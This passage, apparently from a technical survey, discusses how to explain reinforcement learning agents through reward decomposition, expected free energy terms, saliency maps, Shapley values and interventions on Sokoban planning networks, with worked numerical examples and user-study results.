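Decomposed values can also help engineers find such errors. In a lunar landing simulation, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for penalties that could only be negative. They traced the error to the network's optimiser, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The error might have gone unnoticed in the total value. They also found that agents that landed well were guided almost entirely by "shaping" rewards, which are extra rewards for things like a low speed or being near the landing pad. The reward for avoiding a crash had hardly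 any influence.

### Do the explanations help people?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars, which are bar charts of the parts of a decomposed reward, on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack before seeing it. Afterwards, one group saw reward bars with six reward types, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

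The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who did not. The same comparison for saliency maps showed a weaker effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also revealed a mistake in the agent's value estimates. The agent had learned by a version of SARSA and had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. After training, it appeared to attack them only when it had no alternative, but it still predicted large penalties for harming them, even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen reward bars.

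Predictions improved much less consistently. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the experiment, calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea". At three decision points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

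Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with policy summaries, which show an agent acting in selected situations. They chose these situations either at random from the agent's play or because the choice of action there made a large difference to the expected reward. Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people completed the study with a driving simulation and 159 with Ms. Pac-Man.

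Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both the driving task and Ms. Pac-Man. Showing important situations rather than random ones helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and combining them with reward bars gave no significant overall benefit over bars alone. The combination may have helped with harder cases. For a driving agent that valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes, accuracy was 55% with bars and important situations, 44% with bars and random situations, and at most 26% without bars.

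These results are good evidence that people can read reward bars, but weaker evidence that the bars are faithful. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also judged each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, which are the numbers in the bars. And they trained each part separately, so the bars might have included rewards the agent would not collect.

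In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), participants did a similar task with the driving simulation. The explanations were reward bars, videos of what happened after the agent's chosen action and after its second choice, or both. Each participant saw one type of explanation in the first study and all three in the second. The table shows the share of correct answers.

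| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars and videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combined explanation was clearly the most accurate, but 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last. A designer who relied on their ratings would have dropped it.

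Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between ratings and accuracy in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. One explanation divided the expected reward by time instead of by type, showing how much the agent expected to receive on each of the next 40 steps. With this explanation, people chose correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that improvement came from an agent trained to lose lives, the only one with negative rewards. A video of the agent in a similar situation during training did best, at 53.0%, and a saliency map did worst, at 22.5%. The explanation that divided reward by time had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding.

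Even a contrastive explanation may not be better than none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a study of agents with explicit beliefs and goals, found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. But it found no clear benefit from explaining at all, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

None of these studies of reward decomposition asked people which part of the reward determined a particular choice, although a minimal sufficient explanation is meant to show this. A researcher could check people's answers by removing a part and recomputing the ranking of actions.

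### Who chooses the parts

Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. They chose parts that were easy to learn, but a designer who wants to explain an agent might choose different ones. Two correct splits can give different explanations of the same choice, as they can for G.

The problem is worst when the parts interact. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 10 only if a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged. On route 1, parcels arrive on time with probability 0.9 and undamaged with probability 0.8. On route 2, both probabilities are 0.5. If punctuality and damage are independent, the expected reward is 7.2 for route 1 and 2.5 for route 2, a difference of 4.7.

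One designer might give 10 for arriving on time and take it back if the parcel is damaged. Another might give 10 for an undamaged parcel and take it back if it is late. The total reward is the same in every case where the parcel is late, damaged or both, and also when it is neither. But the explanations differ:

| Split | Punctuality part | Damage part | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for punctuality, deduction for damage | +4.0 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
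| Reward for no damage, deduction for lateness | +1.7 | +3.0 | +4.7 |

Punctuality accounts for 85% of route 1's lead in the first split and 36% in the second. Both splits are correct because the reward depends on having punctuality and the other component together.

A designer can avoid this by giving separate rewards for each part, but that changes what the agent learns to do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a reward for a language model that uses tools. The reward adds points for a correct answer and for basing the answer on evidence, then subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. The model can collect the points for evidence even when its answer is wrong. According to the paper, such a sum "describes a good agent without requiring one". Giving those points only when the answer is correct would fix the incentive, but the two parts would then interact,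 and an explanation could no longer separate them cleanly.

Most methods need the reward to be split into parts before training starts. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) notes that designers must build both the agent and its reward function with decomposition in mind. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a language model divide the reward after training. The model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return separate parts. The program then simulates what the trained agent would do next and adds up the rewards of each type.

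They tested this on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. Its network directly outputs the voltages for two pumps, so the agent never compares actions by the parts the language model chose. The explanation therefore fails the computation test. With an accurate simulator, it can still predict the results of the agent's action correctly, but it would not reveal any mistakes in the agent's own expectations. For instance, a simulation of the strategy-game agent attacking an enemy might show no harm to friendly units, and so no sign of the penalties the agent had wrongly learned to expect.

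### What produced the expectation

A reward bar shows how much reward an agent expects but not which parts of the situation led to that expectation. At one decision point in Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No participant who had seen only reward bars predicted this choice correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much weight the agent gave to its own health.

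The same gap appears in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). A robot arm has to pick up cubes in a set order of colours, and its Q-value has one part for colour and one for shape. In one scene it chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Candidate | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
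| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Difference | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

Colour is therefore enough to explain the choice. But both candidates are cubes, and we cannot tell from the values why the network's shape value was much higher for the red one. The cause could be the camera angle, the pickups expected later, or an error in learning.

Lu and colleagues gave a language model these values and their differences so that it could answer questions about the choice. One of the printed differences for shape was −0.279 instead of −0.229. Another had the wrong sign, which made the chosen action look worse on both colour and shape than an alternative it actually beat by 0.070. The language model's answers were reasonable, but they did not depend on the difference with the wrong sign. Someone who asked about that alternative might have received a false explanation.

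One way to find out what produced a value is to change the situation and compute the value again. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this for the undivided value function of an agent called Crafty, which collects items in a game. Adding an item to its inventory lowered the reward it expected. The paper's hypothesis is that the agent uses its inventory to keep track of which rewards it has already collected. If the value were decomposed, the same experiment could show which part of it fell.

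### Reward parts and the terms of G

Reward decomposition and the split of G both divide the score used to rank actions into parts that add up to it, so an engineer can build the same kinds of explanation from either. When the repair robot chooses to read the perfect gauge instead of waiting, reading is better by 0.693 on epistemic value and worse by 0.405 on pragmatic value. The minimal sufficient explanation is "for the information, despite the less preferred outcome". Under the other split, the two actions differ only in risk, where reading is better by 0.288, so the minimal explanation is "because of lower risk". Which explanation is minimal therefore depends on how the score is split.

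On the computation test, an agent that learns its reward parts separately and adds them up does as well as one that adds up the terms of G. As with G, if learning is exact, a designer could divide the same total differently without changing what the agent does. This is true even though the reward agent's case may look stronger, because each reward part has its own training signal and often its own section of the network, whereas the terms of G may be just different groupings of the same three quantities.

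The change test works the same way for both. Without the goal, route 1 would trail by 2 and the robot would take route 2. Without the battery, route 1 would still lead by 1. As with G, the tester has to keep everything else fixed, which here means not retraining the agent.

A minimal sufficient explanation does not replace this test, because it can include a component that the choice does not depend on. If the goal were worth +5, the battery +4 and bumps −3, the explanation would list only the goal as an advantage, since +5 is enough to outweigh −3. But route 1 would still be ahead by 1 without the goal, so the choice would stay the same.

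Reward decomposition and expected free energy (G) decomposition differ most on the label test. A designer names the reward parts for the task, so most people can understand a label such as "bumps" without learning any theory. However, the quality of the names depends on the designer's choices, and the names cannot be compared across tasks. The terms of G have fixed mathematical definitions, so epistemic value means the same thing for a repair robot and a network controller. But epistemic value does not specify what the agent expects to learn about, and pragmatic value does not specify which outcome the agent prefers.

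On the truth test, both decompositions inherit the agent's mistakes. They may be easier to locate in an active inference agent with a hand-written model. If the repair robot's model overstates the accuracy of its gauge, an engineer can find that value and correct it. A Q-value combines the agent's estimates of what will happen and how it will act, so an engineer may see that the expected penalty for harming friendly units is too high but be unable to find the assumption that caused the error.

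### Information in a reward decomposition

A reward decomposition usually has no part for information, even when the agent acts to get it. For a reward-maximising repair robot that has learned to use its gauge, the bars would show −0.405 for missing the blank and +0.852 for the better repair. It would be correct to say that the robot read the gauge because that would lead to a better repair, but the bars would not show that the repair improved because the robot learned where the fault was.

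Some agents have a separate part for exploration. Van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent added random values between 0 and 20 to its actions during the first 50 steps. It also added a bonus for actions it had seldom tried in the current situation, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries. This bonus plays a similar role to novelty in G, but it depends only on how often the agent has tried an action, so a random display and a useful gauge would get the same bonus if the agent had tried each equally often.

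These exploration values affected the agent's choices, so an explanation that showed only the rewards for pellets, fruit and ghosts would be incomplete. The agent also rescaled its values for scoring points before adding its values for ghosts, because otherwise it avoided ghosts too strongly to finish levels. An explanation of the agent's choice would have to show the rescaled values.

### Which terms divide further

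An engineer can combine the two methods by dividing pragmatic value into parts named for the task. This works when the preferences factorise, meaning that the preferred probability of a combined outcome is the product of separate probabilities for each type of outcome. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

E[ln C(o₁, o₂)] = E[ln C₁(o₁)] + E[ln C₂(o₂)]

Suppose a repair robot's preferences assign probability 0.8 to a working machine and 0.6 to a charged battery. A thorough repair gives a working machine 90% of the time and leaves the battery charged 30% of the time. For a quick repair, the figures are 60% and 80%. The thorough repair scores 0.416 nats higher for the machine and 0.203 nats lower for the battery, so its pragmatic value is 0.213 nats higher. The split is exact even if a low battery makes a failed repair more likely, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

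If the robot's preferences about the battery matter only when the machine works, its preferences do not factorise. The engineer then has the same problem as with the parcel that must arrive both on time and undamaged.

Information gain generally does not divide so cleanly, even when the preferences do. The information in two readings is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds to it:

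I(s; o₁, o₂) = I(s; o₁) + I(s; o₂ | o₁)

The second amount depends on what the agent has already learned from the first. The table gives three examples in which the robot looks at two instruments to find out whether part A or part B is faulty.

| Instruments | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect gauges | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Two gauges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.319 |
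| A dial and the light needed to decode it | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the last row, the light is red or green at random. The dial points to the faulty part when the light is red and to the other part when it is green. Neither instrument is useful alone, but together they identify the faulty part.

The difficulty comes from one of the three quantities in G, the entropy of the predicted outcomes. It splits into one term per instrument only if the readings are unrelated, and two useful gauges for the same fault usually agree. Epistemic value and risk both contain this entropy, so neither normally splits by instrument. Expected surprise splits whenever the preferences factorise. Ambiguity, the entropy that remains once the state is known, splits if the instruments' errors are independent, as it does for the two 80% gauges, which contribute 0.500 nats each.

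An engineer can still give each instrument a share of the information by averaging what it adds over both orders of reading. Each perfect gauge then gets 0.347 nats, and so do the dial and the light. But the robot could lose either perfect gauge and still find the fault, whereas losing the dial or the light would leave it with no information about the fault. To distinguish the two pairs, the engineer would need to report what each instrument provides alone and what it adds to the other.

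## Attribution methods for neural policies

Many trained agents compute neither reward parts nor terms of G, so an engineer cannot read either from the program. Their neural networks take in a situation and output a probability for each action, and the steps in between are unlabeled. To explain such an agent, researchers use attribution methods, which assign shares of a network's output to its inputs or internal parts. For example, they might look for the part of the screen that made a game-playing agent move left.

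The network is the agent's policy in the reinforcement learning sense. Attribution is normally post hoc, so its scores play no part in the agent's choice and fail the computation test. They may still point to something that did play a part, but researchers have to show that separately.

### Blurring the screen

A simple way to find out whether a network uses part of an image is to hide that part. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of a video game's screen, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed:

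saliency = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

z is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions before softmax turns them into probabilities, and z′ is the list of scores it gives after the blur. Repeating the calculation across the screen gives a saliency map. Doing the same with the network's estimate of future reward gives a second map.

The best evidence for the saliency method comes from agents with a planted flaw. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random pixels there. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as people, and nobody could tell them apart by watching, but their saliency maps were clearly different. When 31 students judged which of two agents had the more robust strategy, 35.5% chose the control agent after watching ordinary videos and 58.1%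 after watching the same videos with saliency maps.

In that test, the researchers already knew what the flawed agents relied on, which is usually unknown. When the agent set up its winning shot in Pong, the map highlighted its own paddle but little else, and not the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and its opponent. That may be right, but the map shows only that blurring the ball in the current frame had little effect. The network also has a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's course from earlier frames.

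### Saliency for one action

Removing part of an agent's input can change the values of many actions at once. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen has nothing to do with the trap, but earlier methods highlighted it because removing it greatly changes the expected result of every move.

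Their own method gives a feature a high score if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others, without changing how the others compare among themselves. Let Δp be the fall in the chosen action's softmax probability when the feature is removed. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the other actions' relative probabilities after the removal from those before it. Then

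K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent values actions A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and therefore takes A. The table shows the effect of removing each of three features. The blur formula's column treats the values as the network's raw scores.

| Effect of removing the feature | Blur formula | Puri and colleagues' formula | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 1.50 | 0 | A |
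| A falls by 2 | 2.00 | 0.62 | B |
| C rises by 3 | 4.50 | 0.48 | C |

The feature in the top row has no effect on the action probabilities, yet the blur formula gives it a substantial score. Puri and colleagues' formula corrects this, but it also lowers the score of the feature in the bottom row because that feature affects another action, even though it alone explains why the agent chose A and not C. A black pawn in their chess position has a similar role. Removing it would make a different bishop move more attractive, and they count it as irrelevant.

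They tested the maps on 40 chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles, some with a map and some without.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 |
| Puri and colleagues | 72.41% | 67.02 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 |
| Earlier method based on changes in one action's value | 24.60% | 102.26 |

Players did worse with two of the three kinds of map than with no map. The study measures whether a map points people towards the solution, not whether Stockfish relied on the highlighted pieces.

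### Shapley values and a road sign

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that work together or can replace each other, like the robot's dial and light or its two perfect gauges. Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, deal with this by averaging what a feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

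Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i. The quantity v(C) is the network's output when only the features in C are available. For two features, the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a change in output among features that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total change, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never contributes gets nothing. Finally, if an output is a weighted sum of other outputs, each feature's share of it is the same weighted sum of that feature's shares of the other outputs.

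Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend their 2023 work on applying Shapley values to policies. In their example, a self-driving vehicle follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. The first sign has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles.

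Explaining the vehicle's right turn at the first sign requires deciding what it would do if part of the sign were missing. Beechey and colleagues average its behaviour over the situations it encounters that match the remaining information. An alternative is to fill in the missing value at random, even if the resulting combination never occurs.

| Information available | Probability of turning right, matching situations | Probability of turning right, random filling |
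|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrow only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of the arrow** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Share of the distance** | 0.25 | 0 |

With matching situations, the distance gets half the credit although the vehicle never uses it. It gets this credit because "10 miles" appears only on the sign that points right, so knowing the distance is enough to predict the turn. Random filling correctly gives the distance no credit, but it relies on the vehicle's response to a sign that does not exist, one that points left and reads "10 miles". A trained network's response to such a sign could be arbitrary, so Beechey and colleagues prefer matching situations. They stress that users must understand which method they are looking at.

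The shares of credit also depend on which quantity the method explains. At the first junction, both roads are equally long, so the sign gets no credit for the reward the vehicle collects, even though the sign determined the turn. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw. If a perfect agent's equally perfect opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the agent's result, because the agent has to block them. But every square gets zero credit for the *predicted* result, because the prediction is a draw for every board.

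Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows, since 36 features have almost 69 billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains additional networks to estimate the values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 situations, the estimates were very close to the exact values. In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion situations, training converged reliably, but nobody could compute the exact values for comparison. In this larger version, the network that estimates the Shapley values is trained on a second network's estimates of v(C), so it may reproduce that network's errors.

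### The tests of 2018 and 2019

Early saliency maps were accepted mostly because they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this proves little. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

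Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps based on plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and also changed the GradCAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without having learned anything. With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the positive and negative contributions were scrambled.

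These tests can rule out a method, but passing them does not show that a map is right. They were also designed around image classifiers. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied agents, and first reviewed how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims based on saliency in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three had any further evidence.

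Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself, so that the screen always showed a possible situation. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and strong agents often open a tunnel through it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved or mirrored, but it did not.

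In the maze game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts but hardly affected the highlighting. The maps also highlighted enemies at times, apparently when they came close to the player, but moving them closer or further away had practically no effect on their saliency.

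The agent did use the Amidar score, so the saliency map correctly highlighted it, but the map could not show how the agent used it. In Breakout, the map measures only whether blurring the tunnel changes the network's output. The Breakout result does not count against that measurement, but it is evidence against the interpretation that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

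### Evaluation since then

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of randomisation tests depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that randomising the weights greatly changes the saliency maps.

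Work on policies from 2025 uses stricter comparisons where possible. Beechey and Şimşek check their estimates against exact values in small games. For larger games, they call for user studies but have not yet run any. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decided against attribution to inputs because it can depend on subjective interpretation, a concern for which they cite Atrey and colleagues. They instead looked for the agent's plan inside its network, then changed that plan.

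### Changing a plan inside the network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. Its network updates its internal values three times before each move.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal values, predicted for each square the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, often well before the agent moved. They became more accurate when the agent first had to stand still for a few steps, as one would expect if it was still working on its plan.

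A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested the probe's patterns by adding them to the network's internal values. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction leading into it. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

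| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe pattern | Agent's own route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random patterns changed the agent's own route about 30% of the time on average, and their success varied widely from one pattern to another. The 56% success rate for rerouting a box using the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than the 81% rate using the third.

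In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of the network's layers has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. In many channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in one particular direction. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels".

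Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the channels that pass on the next move worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels feed almost directly into the output, so this result is weak evidence about planning. Edits to the channels for box routes worked 86.3% of the time, which is more informative. Edits to the channels for the agent's own route worked only 53.2% of the time. The researchers explain that those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they had not excluded cases where it was.

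The network's weights show how it builds a route. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps so that another route can replace it. An engineer could use this to explain that the agent took a detour because the direct route ran into a wall and the network erased it. Taufeeque and colleagues also drew on this understanding when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards.

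### What kind of evidence a claim needs

The Sokoban studies take the step that was missing from most of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability research should match its claims to its causal evidence. They write about language models, but the argument applies equally to game-playing agents. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether A is associated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at the next.

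In Sokoban, an accurate probe shows that the network's internal values predict the agent's route, but not that they influence it. Bush and colleagues' interventions show that influence for the levels they built. To explain why the agent went left in one particular game, an engineer would have to use a stored copy of the network to rerun that move with the plan altered. The result would apply only to that move and that alteration. Altering the plan by adding a pattern for "never" may also change other things the network represents.

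Joshi and colleagues also ask which explanations fit the evidence equally well. For instance, if ablating one group of channels changes behaviour, ablating another group might have the same effect. The two decompositions of G are an extreme case, because any change in behaviour fits both equally well.

Some agents now leave a written record of their steps, which researchers can also search for the causes of an action. In the benchmark of *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a language model reads such a record and picks out the earliest step that committed the agent to a given action. Each question has exactly one correct answer, so researchers can score the results, which they cannot do with most saliency maps. The language model only reads the record, so to confirm its answer for a new case, someone would have to alter the step it picked and rerun the agent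 from there.

### Attributing the terms of G to observations

Attribution methods work on agents that have no explicit objective when they act, as long as someone can run the network on altered inputs. However, every attribution starts out as a hypothesis. In a hand-built active inference agent, the terms of the expected free energy G are already part of the calculation, so nobody has to discover them. But these terms depend on the agent's belief, and the decomposition does not show which observations led to that belief.

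Suppose the repair robot receives two reports before it decides whether to read the perfect gauge. A heat sensor that is right 80% of the time points to part A, and so does a microphone that is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent. The robot scores only its first step, as it did originally, and takes the option with the lower G.

| Reports used | Belief that A is faulty | Epistemic value of reading | Lead of reading over waiting | Choice |
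|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.693 | +0.288 | Read |
| Heat sensor | 0.800 | 0.500 | +0.095 | Read |
| Microphone | 0.900 | 0.325 | −0.080 | Wait |
| Both | 0.973 | 0.124 | −0.281 | Wait |

With both reports, the split shows that the robot waits because the gauge offers only 0.124 nats of information, too little to make up for the lost blank. The split does not show why the gauge offers so little, but the Shapley formula does. The reports lowered the epistemic value by 0.569 nats, of which 0.197 is due to the heat sensor and 0.372 to the microphone. Under the change test, the robot would have read the gauge without the microphone but would still have waited without the heat sensor. The heat sensor's 35% share therefore does not mean that the choice depended on it.

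Leaving out an observation is easier here than with the road sign, because the robot's generative model already determines what it would believe without a report. The program can skip that update, so nobody has to blur anything or invent an impossible situation. Skipping the update differs from averaging over what the missing report might have been, so an engineer should state which method produced the shares.

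The condition on weighted sums makes the two methods fit together. Beechey and colleagues do not discuss expected free energy, but it follows from that condition that an observation's share of a score equals the sum of its shares of the score's terms. Suppose the designer now prefers the reading "A" at 0.15 and "B" at 0.05, instead of 0.10 each. The robot's pragmatic value then also depends on its belief, and the two reports change the lead of reading over waiting as follows:

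| Report | Through pragmatic value | Through epistemic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat sensor | +0.205 | −0.197 | +0.008 |
| Microphone | +0.315 | −0.372 | −0.057 |
| Both | +0.520 | −0.569 | −0.049 |

The heat sensor's report made the preferred reading much more likely and the gauge much less informative, and these two effects nearly cancelled in the total. An attribution method applied only to the total would therefore give the sensor almost no credit. Splitting the total into risk and ambiguity would not reveal the two effects either, because ambiguity is zero for both options, so risk changes by exactly as much as the total.

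Explaining an agent whose beliefs come from a neural network may require both decomposition and attribution. If the network turns a camera image into a belief, a log can show that reading the gauge was worth 0.124 nats, but not what in the image made the agent so confident. To find out, an engineer can blur part of the image, recompute the belief and see how each term changes for every option. The resulting map needs the same checks as earlier attribution methods. Replacing the network's weights with random ones should change the map, and moving the real object should confirm what blurring its image suggested. If another network predicts G as a single number, the engineer can attribute only the total and may miss effects that cancel out.

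Interventions of the kind used on Sokoban agents can also test the split. With equal preferences for the two readings, the robot waits after both reports have arrived. If an engineer sets its belief back to 0.5 and changes nothing else, it should read the gauge, because reading now leads by 0.288 nats. If it still waits, its action does not depend on its belief in the way the formula implies. For example, the network may have learned to map the image directly to the action, in which case the displayed terms do not explain what the robot did.

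## Explaining humans and other systems by fitting an active inference model

To explain a person's choices, researchers write an active inference model of the task, adjust its parameters until its choices resemble the person's, and describe the person in terms of the model. They do this because they can't set a person's beliefs directly, the way an engineer can set the repair robot's belief back to 0.5 and see whether it still waits.

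The robot's program calculates expected free energy (G) before the robot acts. When a researcher fits a model to a person's behavior, the only known calculation of G is the one the researcher makes after the person has chosen. "She asked for directions because the information was worth more to her than the delay" may still be true, but the fitted model alone can't show whether she calculated G when she chose.

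### Fitting and comparing models

A model that turns scores into probabilities gives every possible choice some probability. To fit it, researchers multiply together the probabilities it gave to the choices the person actually made. The product is the likelihood, and they search for the parameter values that make it as high as possible. These parameters might include the precision, the strength of the preferences and a weight on information gain.

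A model with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. A lower score is better.

### Two robots that make the same choices

Suppose a repair robot arrives without documentation. A tester offers it the perfect gauge 100 times, always with the two faults equally likely, and the robot reads the gauge 57 times.

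The original robot's model would fit this record well. It assigns a preference of 0.10 to each reading and 0.15 to a blank, but the expected information still gives the act of reading a lead of 0.288 nats. With equal habits and a precision of 1, the robot reads with probability 0.571.

A second robot has no epistemic term and simply prefers gauge readings to blanks. It assigns a preference probability of 0.20 to each reading and 0.15 to a blank. Its expected surprise is 1.609 for reading and 1.897 for waiting, so reading leads by 0.288 again. The two robots have the same choice probabilities at every precision, so the log-likelihood of the record is −68.3 for both, and more trials of the same kind would not tell them apart.

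If the curious model had an adjustable preference and an adjustable weight on information, while the gauge-liking model had only the preference, the BIC would favour the gauge-liking model by 4.6, even for a record produced by a curious robot.

To tell the two robots apart, the tester has to change the situation. Suppose the robot first learns that the fault is in part A with probability 0.9. Reading the gauge now provides only 0.325 nats of information, so for the curious robot, reading is worse than waiting by 0.080. For the robot that likes gauges, reading is still better by 0.288. If each robot takes its best option, the tester can tell them apart after one choice. If they sample their actions at a precision of 1, the curious robot reads with probability 0.480 and the other with probability 0.571. The tester would then need to see about 180 choices by a curious robot to reach odds of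 20 to 1 that it is curious.

One such test is not enough to rule out a lack of curiosity. A robot with no curiosity and preferences of 0.126 for the reading "A" and 0.317 for "B" would match the curious robot both at equal beliefs and at 90% for A. The tester can tell the two apart by making part B the likely culprit. At 90% for B, the robot without curiosity takes a reading, with a lead of 0.656 nats, while the curious robot waits.

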